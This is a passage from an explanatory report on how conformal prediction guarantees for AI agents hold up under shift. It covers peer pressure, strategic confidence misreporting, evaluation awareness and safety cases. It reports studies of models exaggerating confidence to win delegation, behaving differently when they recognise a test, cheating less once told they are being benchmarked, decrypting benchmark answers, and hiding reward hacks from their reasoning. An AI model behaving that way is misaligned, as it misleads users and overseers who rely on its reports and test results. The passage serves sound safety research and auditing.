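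*Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse in this way, before accuracy drops, when developers fine-tune a language model on one task after another. Standard tests of fine-tuned models measure whether the model is still accurate, so they can miss the problem. The paper's remedy is to keep a small labelled set for each task and recompute the thresholds after every update. This takes little work if the labels exist, but some deployed systems may not have them.

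The same trained model can lose coverage if someone changes how it runs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a 90% target. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same inference configuration (the set-up for producing answers). When the configurations differed, average coverage fell to 63.9%, and coverage was 50.8% in the worst case. A certificate for a model therefore has to specify its inference configuration too.

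Recalibration restores average coverage but can change many individual decisions. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) studies image classifiers that gain new labels over time. For example, a product catalogue might send an image for manual review whenever the prediction set includes "damaged packaging". Across eleven settings, recalibrating after an update changed at least one old decision on 53% to 90% of new images. Anyone who had checked how the earlier system behaved in dangerous cases would have to check again. Calibrating each label separately can keep the old decisions stable, but it makes the prediction sets larger.

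### Wrong answers from other agents

Agents that work together read one another's messages, which can change a model's scores even when the model and the task stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured this with four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated on the answers each model gave alone, then showed each model the same questions along with answers attributed to other agents.

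With a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% when models answered alone. It fell to 73.9% when the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or unanimously gave the right answer. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage was 69.8% under unanimous wrong answers. Raising the target to 95% reduced the drop in the main experiment from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6. At 99% the drop disappeared, but only because the prediction sets then contained almost every option.

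Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, or score shift for short. The questions have the same distribution as before, but the context changes the score that the model gives to the correct answer. To calculate the effect, let s₀ be the correct answer's score when the model works alone, s₁ its score after the model reads the other answers, and q̂ the threshold. The set covers the correct answer when its score is at most q̂, so

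lost coverage = P(s₀ ≤ q̂ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ q̂ < s₀)

The first term is the share of cases that leave the covered group, and the second is the share that enter it. Cases that stay on the same side of the threshold don't affect coverage, however far their scores move. In one run of 1,000 questions, 198 left the covered group and 32 entered it, so the number covered fell from 901 to 735, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

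The identity explains lost coverage after the fact but can't predict the loss for a new model. A model's confidence when working alone doesn't predict it either. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave correct answers nearly the same average probability when working alone (0.74 and 0.75). After they read the wrong answers, this probability fell by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma's coverage stayed at 90% while Qwen's fell to 61%. Coverage also fell to 63% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the most confident model tested.

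A better predictor was how often a model changed its answer to match the others. In two groups of six models, the rank correlations between this rate and coverage under pressure were −0.89 and −0.71. A developer can measure the rate before choosing a model. Newer and much larger models may lose more or less coverage than the models in this experiment did.

Models can agree on a wrong answer even without an attacker. In the debates studied by Wang and colleagues, all three models agreed on a wrong answer to 14% of the questions. Suppose an agent's peers are unanimously wrong that often and unanimously right the rest of the time. If coverage is 74% when the peers are wrong and 94% when they are right, it averages about 91%, so an engineer who monitors only the average sees nothing wrong. Coverage when the peers are wrong would probably be below 74%, because questions that mislead several models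 tend to be hard.

The shift also affects when a system asks for help. Hu and Su combined the four models' probabilities and let the system act whenever the prediction set contained only one option. Among the questions where the other agents' answers turned the system's top choice from right to wrong, 12% of the sets contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without consulting anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the figure was 71%.

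### Why reweighting doesn't help

The usual correction for a changed mix of tasks comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It gives each calibration task a weight equal to

how likely the task is in deployment / how likely it was in calibration

If workshop tasks made up 10% of the calibration tasks but make up 40% of the robot's new tasks, each workshop task gets a weight of 4 and each kitchen task a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The threshold then reflects the new mix. The method requires these weights to be known or accurately estimated, and assumes that the relationship between each input and its correct answer hasn't changed.

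In the peer-pressure experiment, every question was as likely in testing as in calibration, so all the weights equal 1 and the correction does nothing. Treating the other agents' messages as part of the input would not help either, because the calibration data contain no such messages. The denominator of the ratio is then zero, and no weighting can make up for the missing cases. Hu and Su add that an attacker could keep changing the messages, leaving no fixed distribution to estimate.

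Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restores coverage to 90.0%. For the combined system, the probability an option needs to enter the set falls from 0.103 to 0.009. Pressure pushes many correct answers down to very low probabilities, so a cut-off that keeps 90% of correct answers also keeps most wrong ones. The average set grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acts alone on only 3.6% of questions and passes the rest to a person, compared with acting alone on 44.6% with no pressure and clean calibration.

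But most of that drop comes from the pressure itself. With the original threshold, the system already acted alone on only 9.2% of questions under pressure. Recalibration stops it from acting alone on many of those, which makes it safer but can't recover the information that the model's scores have lost.

Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the pressure the system will face. If that pressure comes from ordinary cooperation among agents, an engineer may be able to collect these examples by calibrating the whole group in normal operation. This is more realistic than calibrating one model alone, but any change to another agent could then invalidate the threshold.

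### People who adapt to the agent

People also react to what an agent does. A pedestrian may step back from a car that drives aggressively but walk in front of one that drives cautiously. If an engineer calibrates predictions of how pedestrians move and then changes how the car drives, the pedestrians change how they walk and the calibration no longer applies. Recalibrating changes the car's driving again, so the problem repeats.

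Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by adding a safety margin for each policy change. Their threshold is a radius r around each predicted path, and the vehicle plans to stay clear of everything inside it. After running the current policy many times, they compute the radius q that those runs require. The radius for the next policy must satisfy

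r_next ≥ q + κ × |r_next − r|

where κ limits how strongly a change in the radius affects other people's movements through the vehicle's new plan. If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a drone simulation, the first radius was 8 metres, the first runs required 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. An engineer who went directly to 1.31 metres would be assuming that the other drones wouldn't react to the bolder flight path. After five updates the radius was about 1.02 metres.

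In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this method kept coverage, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed within the predicted region, at its 90% target while improving the car's route. Coverage fell to nearly zero when the threshold was computed only once. It also fell to nearly zero in early rounds when the threshold was recalibrated every time without the extra margin, but recovered once the policy had stopped changing much. In the drone simulation, however, every method avoided all collisions because the other drones had also learned to avoid them.

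The method requires a safe starting policy, fresh runs after every update (1,000 per round in the car simulation) and a known limit on how strongly others react. Such a limit is plausible for movement over a few seconds, but it would be much harder to justify for a language agent whose users gradually write vaguer instructions or stop reading its questions.

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace most of the real runs with a simulator. The robot makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would react to it, recalibrates on the simulated paths and plans again. This is fast enough to do while the robot moves, but the guarantee depends on real people behaving like the simulated ones.

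### Allowing for shifts in advance

Robust conformal methods choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. If the total variation distance is at most δ, calibrating for a miss rate of ε − δ guarantees a miss rate of at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.03, the engineer calibrates for a 2% miss rate, and the robot asks more questions. With the same ε and a δ of 0.05 or more, the robot has to keep every option. The peer-pressure shift moved a net 16.6% of cases across the threshold, so the distance was at least 0.166, and the method would have to keep every option to guarantee a miss rate below 16.6%.

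*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the necessary allowance by measuring something that drives the shift, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the current density, so the robust threshold has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and real data. In simulation, the method was safer than one with a fixed calibration set. Someone still has to choose the size of the allowance, and a shift caused by something nobody measures could exceed it.

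### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods instead correct the threshold as mistakes occur. A common one, quantile tracking, updates the threshold after every task by

q_next = q + γ × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. The threshold settles where there are nine successes for every miss.

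This method works for any sequence of tasks, even one with no stable distribution. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average miss rate over T tasks differs from the target α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, the average miss rate can be as high as 31% over the first 100 tasks and 12.1% over the first 1,000.

Quantile tracking requires the correct answer after every task, but a robot often acts without feedback. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides each update by the probability of receiving feedback. If the robot gets feedback a fifth of the time, each piece counts five times as much. This correction requires knowing that probability. In the experiments, the person stepped in with a fixed probability of 20%, in addition to answering the robot's requests. Real people probably intervene more often when they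 notice a mistake and less often when they trust the robot.

In one simulation, a robot learned to place a cup where an expert wanted it, and the expert then chose a different place. The share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60%, compared with about 30% for a method that asks the expert when several copies of the robot's policy disagree. The robot's intervals missed the expert's action 40% of the time at the moment of the change, later falling to 20%. The other method's miss rate peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two methods performed about equally well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the long run, while real deployments are finite.

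### Learned help triggers under shift

An agent could also learn when to ask for help instead of relying on a calibrated threshold. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tests this with a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm's model produces movements as sequences of tokens. A small second network uses four measures of uncertainty for each token to predict whether the robot needs help at that step. The conformal alternative reduces the whole sequence to one uncertainty score and sets a threshold that should miss at most 20% of the cases where help is needed.

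Each method had two versions, one using an expert's judgement of every step and the other using only whether the whole run succeeded. The familiar setting had 160 runs, and the shifted setting had 469 runs with objects in new positions or objects the robot hadn't seen. The table compares the triggers with the expert's step-by-step labels. Its conformal rows use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability.

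| Trigger | Labels used | Needed help requested, familiar | Needed help requested, shifted | Requests that were needed, familiar | Requests that were needed, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Every step | 78.4% | 42.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Conformal | Every step | 81.8% | 74.8% | 32.3% | 45.1% |
| Learned | Outcome of run | 18.5% | 9.6% | 85.3% | 70.5% |
| Conformal | Outcome of run | 76.3% | 9.7% | 32.4% | 53.2% |

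In the familiar setting, the learned trigger with step labels was clearly better because it caught almost as many of the steps that needed help as the conformal trigger did, with far fewer unnecessary requests. Under the shift, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The reported figures imply that the share of such steps rose from about 27% to 43%, yet the learned trigger still asked for help at only about a quarter of steps.

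The conformal trigger with step labels still caught three-quarters of those steps, but mainly because it made the agent ask at roughly 70% of steps in both settings. Nothing guaranteed this result once the tasks had changed. The other conformal trigger, calibrated on run outcomes, fell from catching 76.3% to 9.7%.

Karli and colleagues conclude that tracking uncertainty over the sequence of tokens works better than using a single score. But the two methods they compared used different scores and set the threshold differently, so the comparison doesn't show that learning should replace calibration. An engineer could calibrate the learned trigger's output on held-out steps, which would add a guarantee for familiar tasks and probably require fewer requests than the simple conformal trigger. That threshold would also need fresh labels in the new kitchen.

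## What happens when the agent misreports or behaves differently under test?

An agent may also have a reason to report false scores. In strategic misreporting, an agent reports a confidence that differs from its own estimate because the report affects what it gains.

Misreporting does not by itself break a coverage guarantee. An agent that exaggerates in the same way during calibration and in use keeps its coverage, although its prediction sets become less useful. The guarantee breaks when the agent's reports depend on whether someone is testing it.

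### Consistent and inconsistent exaggeration

The coverage proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for dishonest scores as long as the agent produces them the same way throughout. If an agent squared every probability before reporting it, the order would stay the same and so would every prediction set. Other distortions destroy information, and calibration compensates with larger sets.

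Suppose a robot chooses between two plans on each task, with 400 calibration tasks and ε = 0.05. On 320 easy tasks, the model identifies the correct plan and gives it a probability of 0.99. On the other 80, it cannot tell which plan is correct, so a truthful report would be 0.50 for each. A model that exaggerates its confidence instead picks one plan at random, reports 0.99 for it and is wrong about half the time. The threshold is the 381st smallest score.

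| Reports during calibration | Reports in use | Cut-off | Tasks where the robot asks | Tasks where the set misses the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| Exaggerated | Exaggerated | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| Truthful | Exaggerated | 0.50 | 0% | 10% |
| Exaggerated | Truthful | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

If the robot exaggerates both during calibration and in use, it asks about every task, which is a nuisance but not a danger. If it is truthful during calibration and exaggerates only in use, it never asks. It then guesses on every hard task and misses the correct plan twice as often as the 5% limit allows.

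### What the guarantee becomes

Let p be the share of deployed tasks on which the agent behaves differently from how it would have behaved during calibration. A set can miss the correct plan only if it would have missed it anyway, which has probability at most ε, or if the agent's behaviour changed. Therefore

P(the prediction set contains the correct plan) ≥ 1 − ε − p

In the example, p is 0.20, so the bound assures only 75% coverage, although actual coverage is 90%. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every change in behaviour causes a miss. By the same argument, a limit of α on the probability of harm becomes α + p. Even a p of 1% is enough for the agent to behave differently on every dangerous task, if such tasks make up 1% of the total.

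The bound resembles the one for shifted scores, but here the calibration data contain no information about the size of the change. An agent with p = 0 and an agent with p = 0.5 can give identical reports on every calibration task, so collecting more tasks reduces uncertainty about how the agent behaves under test but doesn't help estimate p.

A model that behaves differently under test can change the plans it proposes as well as the scores it gives them. In KnowNo, the same model writes four candidate plans and then scores them. If it writes a different kind of list in deployment, the engineer will have set the threshold using plans unlike those the robot now has to choose between. More trustworthy scores would not add a good plan that the model never proposed. At best, a good scorer could give "an option not listed here" a high probability, so that the robot asks for help.

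### When exaggeration pays

An agent can have a reason to exaggerate even if nobody designed it to deceive. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a user who faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay a smaller fee to an agent that may fail. The agent privately knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it does only on the tasks she delegates.

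In their experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, her effort subtracts 0.50, which leaves her with 0.50. If she delegates it, there is a fee of 0.10. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one, so delegating leaves her with an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. With honest reports, she would delegate only the easy tasks.

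Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because an agent expected to be honest would gain by lying. If the user expects honesty, she delegates after every "high" report and attributes any failure to bad luck, since even an honest agent fails on 15% of easy tasks. An agent with a hard task can therefore report "high", collect the fee and lose no reputation. The proof covers a two-round game and excludes equilibria whose final round both sides would want to change.

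In equilibrium, the user suspects exaggeration, and the agent weighs the current fee against future ones. If its reputation would survive a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, it still exaggerates on every hard task when it cares enough about the current fee, but otherwise only on some. In that last case, it exaggerates more often the more the user trusts it, because a trusting user forgives more. The agent may also under-report, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

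Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. They told it its exact chance of success each time, so it could not misreport by honest mistake. Across 4,000 trials with varying reputations and weights on the current fee, the model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In cases where the theory predicts that the agent will always exaggerate, the model did so 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

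The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent whose reports need not be true, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how much one model exaggerates when its instructions reward exaggeration, and is weak evidence of what models do unprompted. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive.

In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. When asked plainly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the answers right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Among answers with at least 90% reported confidence, the share that were correct fell from 86.8% to 74.0%.

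Given these results, an engineer who calibrated on reports made inside the game would get a valid threshold but a weaker signal, because the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. An engineer who calibrated with plain questions, then deployed the agent where it gained from delegation, would get a threshold that no longer fits. If the system acted alone whenever the agent reported confidence of 0.90 or above, its error rate would rise from 13% to 26%. This would happen even if the agent didn't recognise a test, because the calibration tasks would lack the incentive.

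Recalibration can't fully restore the information lost when a model exaggerates, just as it couldn't under peer pressure. In the first experiment, a user who took the model's exaggerated reports at face value lost 68% of the potential gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss.

### Confidence that runs backwards

A model's stated confidence can mislead even when no reward depends on it. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. The questions included common facts, true but implausible facts, and plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models reported the highest confidence when they were fabricating an answer.

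The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It was between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. Mason and Anand attribute this to training that rewards fluent text, since an invented answer can be fluent while recall of an obscure fact is often hesitant.

If the inversion is the same in calibration and in use, coverage still holds, but the robot asks about many correct answers before it asks about the ones it made up. An engineer who noticed this could reverse the scale, which would change an AUC of 0.28 to 0.72, but the fix would work only while the inversion lasted.

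### Whether models recognise a test

For p to depend on testing, the agent must respond to something that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents a clear case in which a model working on a web-research benchmark recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

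*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from several laboratories that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Explicit remarks about being tested are less common than the internal signs, and appeared in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration tasks built from templates, like those in KnowNo's simulations, probably resemble a benchmark more than a conversation.

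Awareness of being tested seems to be affecting models' choices more often. For its latest models, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal states in each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge then scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The result also matters for the public model Claude Fable 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards.

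Smaller open models are worse at recognizing tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and models with two billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection more than making it larger did.

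Part of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests was sensitivity to the format of benchmark questions. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of the prompts independently, the best AUC fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed to recognise tests dropped to about chance. This offers little reassurance for calibration, because a model that responds to format can still behave differently on a calibration set with an unusual format.

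### Whether recognition changes what they do

Because recognition alone doesn't make p positive, Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour under test minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test cases, and the safety claim allows up to 10%. If the rate in ordinary use is 20 percentage points higher, it is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

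They also prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal a difference between them. If the two conditions have equal weight, a model that behaves well in every test and never in use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. A measured difference gives a minimum for p, because a rate can't move by 20 points unless behaviour changes on at least 20% of tasks. It gives no maximum, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

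Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. OpenAI states that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test that gave models a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and both conditions were tests, so neither rate shows how often the model cheats in real use. But if the difference is real, it appeared between two successive versions, and an estimate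 of p for the old version would have been useless for the new one.

Other findings suggest the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

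The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. If an agent's scores followed the same pattern, an engineer who calibrated it under test conditions would set too strict a threshold, and the robot would err on the side of safety by asking more often than necessary.

Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models on harmful requests with four framings, and only 21 of the 140 effects on compliance were significant. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, but it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real. For one model, Qwen2-7B, a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points. In Alt's robot tests, models suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-answer runs and 6% of command-by-command runs, but this suspicion had no systematic influence on the outcome.

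These results rule out a general correction for evaluation awareness, because the effect may be absent, large or in the safe direction, depending on the model and on what it takes the test to be about. Nayan and colleagues compared different measures of awareness and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant, so a model's ability to recognise tests is a poor guide to how much its behaviour will change. For the same reason, cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing the 43% figure with almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, without which an engineer can't derive p from the figure.

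### How training can separate reports from conduct

Training can also cause a reported signal to lose its connection to behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks" (ways of getting a high grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks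 about as often at the end as at the start.

The penalty changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Suppose an engineer had used the early model to calibrate a help trigger, which makes the robot ask a person whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The trigger would have missed 11.2% of the early model's shortcuts, within a limit of 15%, but 36.4% after training. Recalibrating would reveal the problem but could not fix it, because the trigger cannot detect a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. The training run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It could happen without the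 model intending to hide anything. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Rewarding truthful reports

One approach is to remove the agent's reason to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule rates a forecaster's report against the outcome so that an honest report earns the best score on average. Arghal and colleagues note that some of these guarantees fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision or when the decision affects the outcome. Delegation has both problems, because the agent has a stake in getting the task and its performance can be observed only if it is chosen.

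Simple changes to the payment can still help. In the Confidence Game, paying the fee only for success is not enough, because an agent with a 0.15 chance of success on a hard task still expects to earn 0.015 by reporting "high" and nothing by reporting "low". If it also loses 0.05 for each failure, reporting "high" has an expected loss of 0.0275 on a hard task and an expected gain of 0.0775 on an easy one, so in a single round the agent does best by reporting truthfully.

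This calculation assumes that the user notices every failure. If the agent collects the fee for failures that go unnoticed, the user has to catch nearly four in five of them for the 0.05 penalty to work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of silent defects in an agent's code. At that rate the penalty would have to be about 0.20, and a harsh penalty for noticed failures also gives the agent an incentive to favour failures that are hard to notice. A language model can't be paid money, and its incentives come from training. A developer would therefore have to build the fee and penalty into the training reward, then check whether the model's behaviour follows them outside training.

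### Taking the score from elsewhere

An engineer can also stop relying on what the agent says about itself. Mason and Anand prove, under their formal assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only text can't reliably tell a well-founded answer from a plausible invention when checking it takes more resources than the supervisor has. They recommend using the probabilities the model computes as it writes each token. The entropy of those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.757, while no combination of textual features exceeded 0.70. When the supervisor could check only 10%, 20% or 30% of answers, entropy outperformed the text-based methods by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

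KnowNo already works this way, because it reads the probability of each answer letter instead of asking the model to state its confidence. But the improvement is modest, and entropy is misleading for invented citations, which the models produce with lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand's argument that a model can't adjust its entropy separately from its accuracy applies to standard training. If developers rewarded low entropy, it might stop reflecting the model's behaviour, as the written reasoning did in Google's run.

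A model's internal activations could also show which calibration tasks it takes for tests. Nayan and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes kept an AUC above 0.98 even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. An engineer could compare coverage on the calibration tasks that a probe marks as recognised with coverage on the rest. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would be weak reassurance because both groups are calibration tasks.

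An outside score removes exaggeration from the agent's report, but it doesn't make the agent behave consistently, so p still includes every task on which the agent would have written different plans under test.

### Auditing real tasks

Labelled tasks from actual use are the only direct evidence about p. If an engineer picks tasks at random after the agent has finished them, the agent can't have treated them differently from the others. Random selection also makes the picked tasks exchangeable with the remaining tasks from the same period. A threshold computed from the picked tasks' recorded scores therefore has the usual guarantee for the remaining tasks, with no need to subtract p.

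Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, which compares the two conditions and then restricts the safety claim to what the comparison supports. If the agent behaves worse under test, a limit on harm measured in the test also holds in real use. If it behaves better under test, harm in real use may exceed that limit. If nobody can estimate the difference, the test supports no conclusion about real use. The comparison needs the same scoring rule in both conditions, because a stricter grader in one could otherwise look like a change in the agent.

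Audits need many tasks to detect a small change. A drop in coverage from 95% to 85% would be obvious in 400 audited tasks, but a drop to 94% would take about 1,900 to detect at two standard errors. A change confined to rare, dangerous tasks would take far more. Someone also has to work out afterwards which plan was correct, and by then any harm has already happened.

To avoid that harm, an engineer could have a person approve every plan at first while the system records the agent's scores on real tasks. This gives labelled data from the right kitchen, users and incentives before the agent acts alone. But the agent's circumstances change again when the approvals stop, and the recorded tasks can't show whether its behaviour will change too. The engineer would have to keep auditing afterwards, starting with tasks where a mistake can be undone.

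## What a coverage result can support in a safety case

An audit of real tasks gives a company a measured figure, but someone still has to argue from that figure that the agent is safe to use. A safety case sets out this argument in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them.

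Safety cases for AI usually consist of claims, arguments and evidence, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent will not leak customer data". Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes relevant facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, down to a level that evidence can support directly. A good safety case also deals with "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence if true. For a coverage result, one defeater is that the labellers overlooked the same dangers as the model.

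In a safety case, the coverage figure is the evidence and the conformal theorem is the argument. Together they support a claim about prediction sets, but the top-level claim is about harm.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments for the safety of AI into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. A developer shows that the AI system could not do the harm in any realistic setting, for instance because it fails easier stand-in tasks even after training on them.
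- **Control:** the robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber could steal the diamond but does not steal. A developer shows that the system behaves as intended even though it could do harm.
- **Deference:** the head of a security company vouches for the diamond's safety. A developer relies on the judgement of another AI system that has earned enough trust to give advice.

A coverage result mainly supports a trustworthiness argument, the argument that an agent will behave safely even though it could cause harm. An agent that can send email can leak data, so its developer can't argue that it is incapable of doing so. A trustworthiness argument requires reliable evaluations in a wide variety of circumstances and a reason to expect the same behaviour after deployment. Clymer and colleagues see two main obstacles, distribution shift and "black swans", which are rare inputs that cause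 catastrophic behaviour but are unlikely to appear in a test. Marginal coverage assumes there is no distribution shift, and it is an average over all inputs, so black swans have little effect on it.

### An office agent with 95% coverage

Suppose a company wants a language agent to handle its 40 employees' requests about files, calendars and email, and to use KnowNo's rule to decide when to ask for help. The agent would handle 200 requests a day, or about 12,000 over the three months for which the company wants approval.

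The company draws 400 past requests at random and has people label the correct action for each. To be 99% confident that this particular calibration set gives at least 95% coverage, it has to use the 390th smallest score as the threshold, which amounts to calibrating for 2.7% misses. The result supports the following claim:

> From January to March 2027, the agent's prediction set will contain the correct action for at least 95% of requests, with 99% confidence over the random draw of the calibration set. The claim applies to requests from the same distribution as the requests these employees made in September and October 2026, and to the model version, prompt, tools and settings on file. The correct action is the one that two trained labellers judged both intended and safe, with a third settling disagreements.

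All of these qualifications are necessary. If the company dropped the requests on which the labellers disagreed, it would remove many of the hard cases from calibration, though employees would still make such requests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly ties every claim about a robot to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment, division of authority and body of evidence.

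The model version is hard to guarantee because the provider may change it without the company's knowledge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 for a series of tests, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only trace of the switch was a field in the record of each call. The company should therefore log which version answered every request.

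The 99% confidence also depends on the 400 requests being independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction for tests that come in clusters:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If the company had taken ten requests from each employee and ρ were 0.1, the 400 requests would carry about as much information as 211 independent ones.

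### What else the conclusion needs

Clymer and colleagues advise developers to specify the unacceptable outcomes before they assess the system. The company defines serious harm as leaking confidential data, permanently destroying records or sending money to the wrong account. Its top-level claim is that the chance of any such harm over the three months is at most 1%. (Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit for a catastrophe, and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.) The company needs five more claims to get from the coverage result to its top-level claim.

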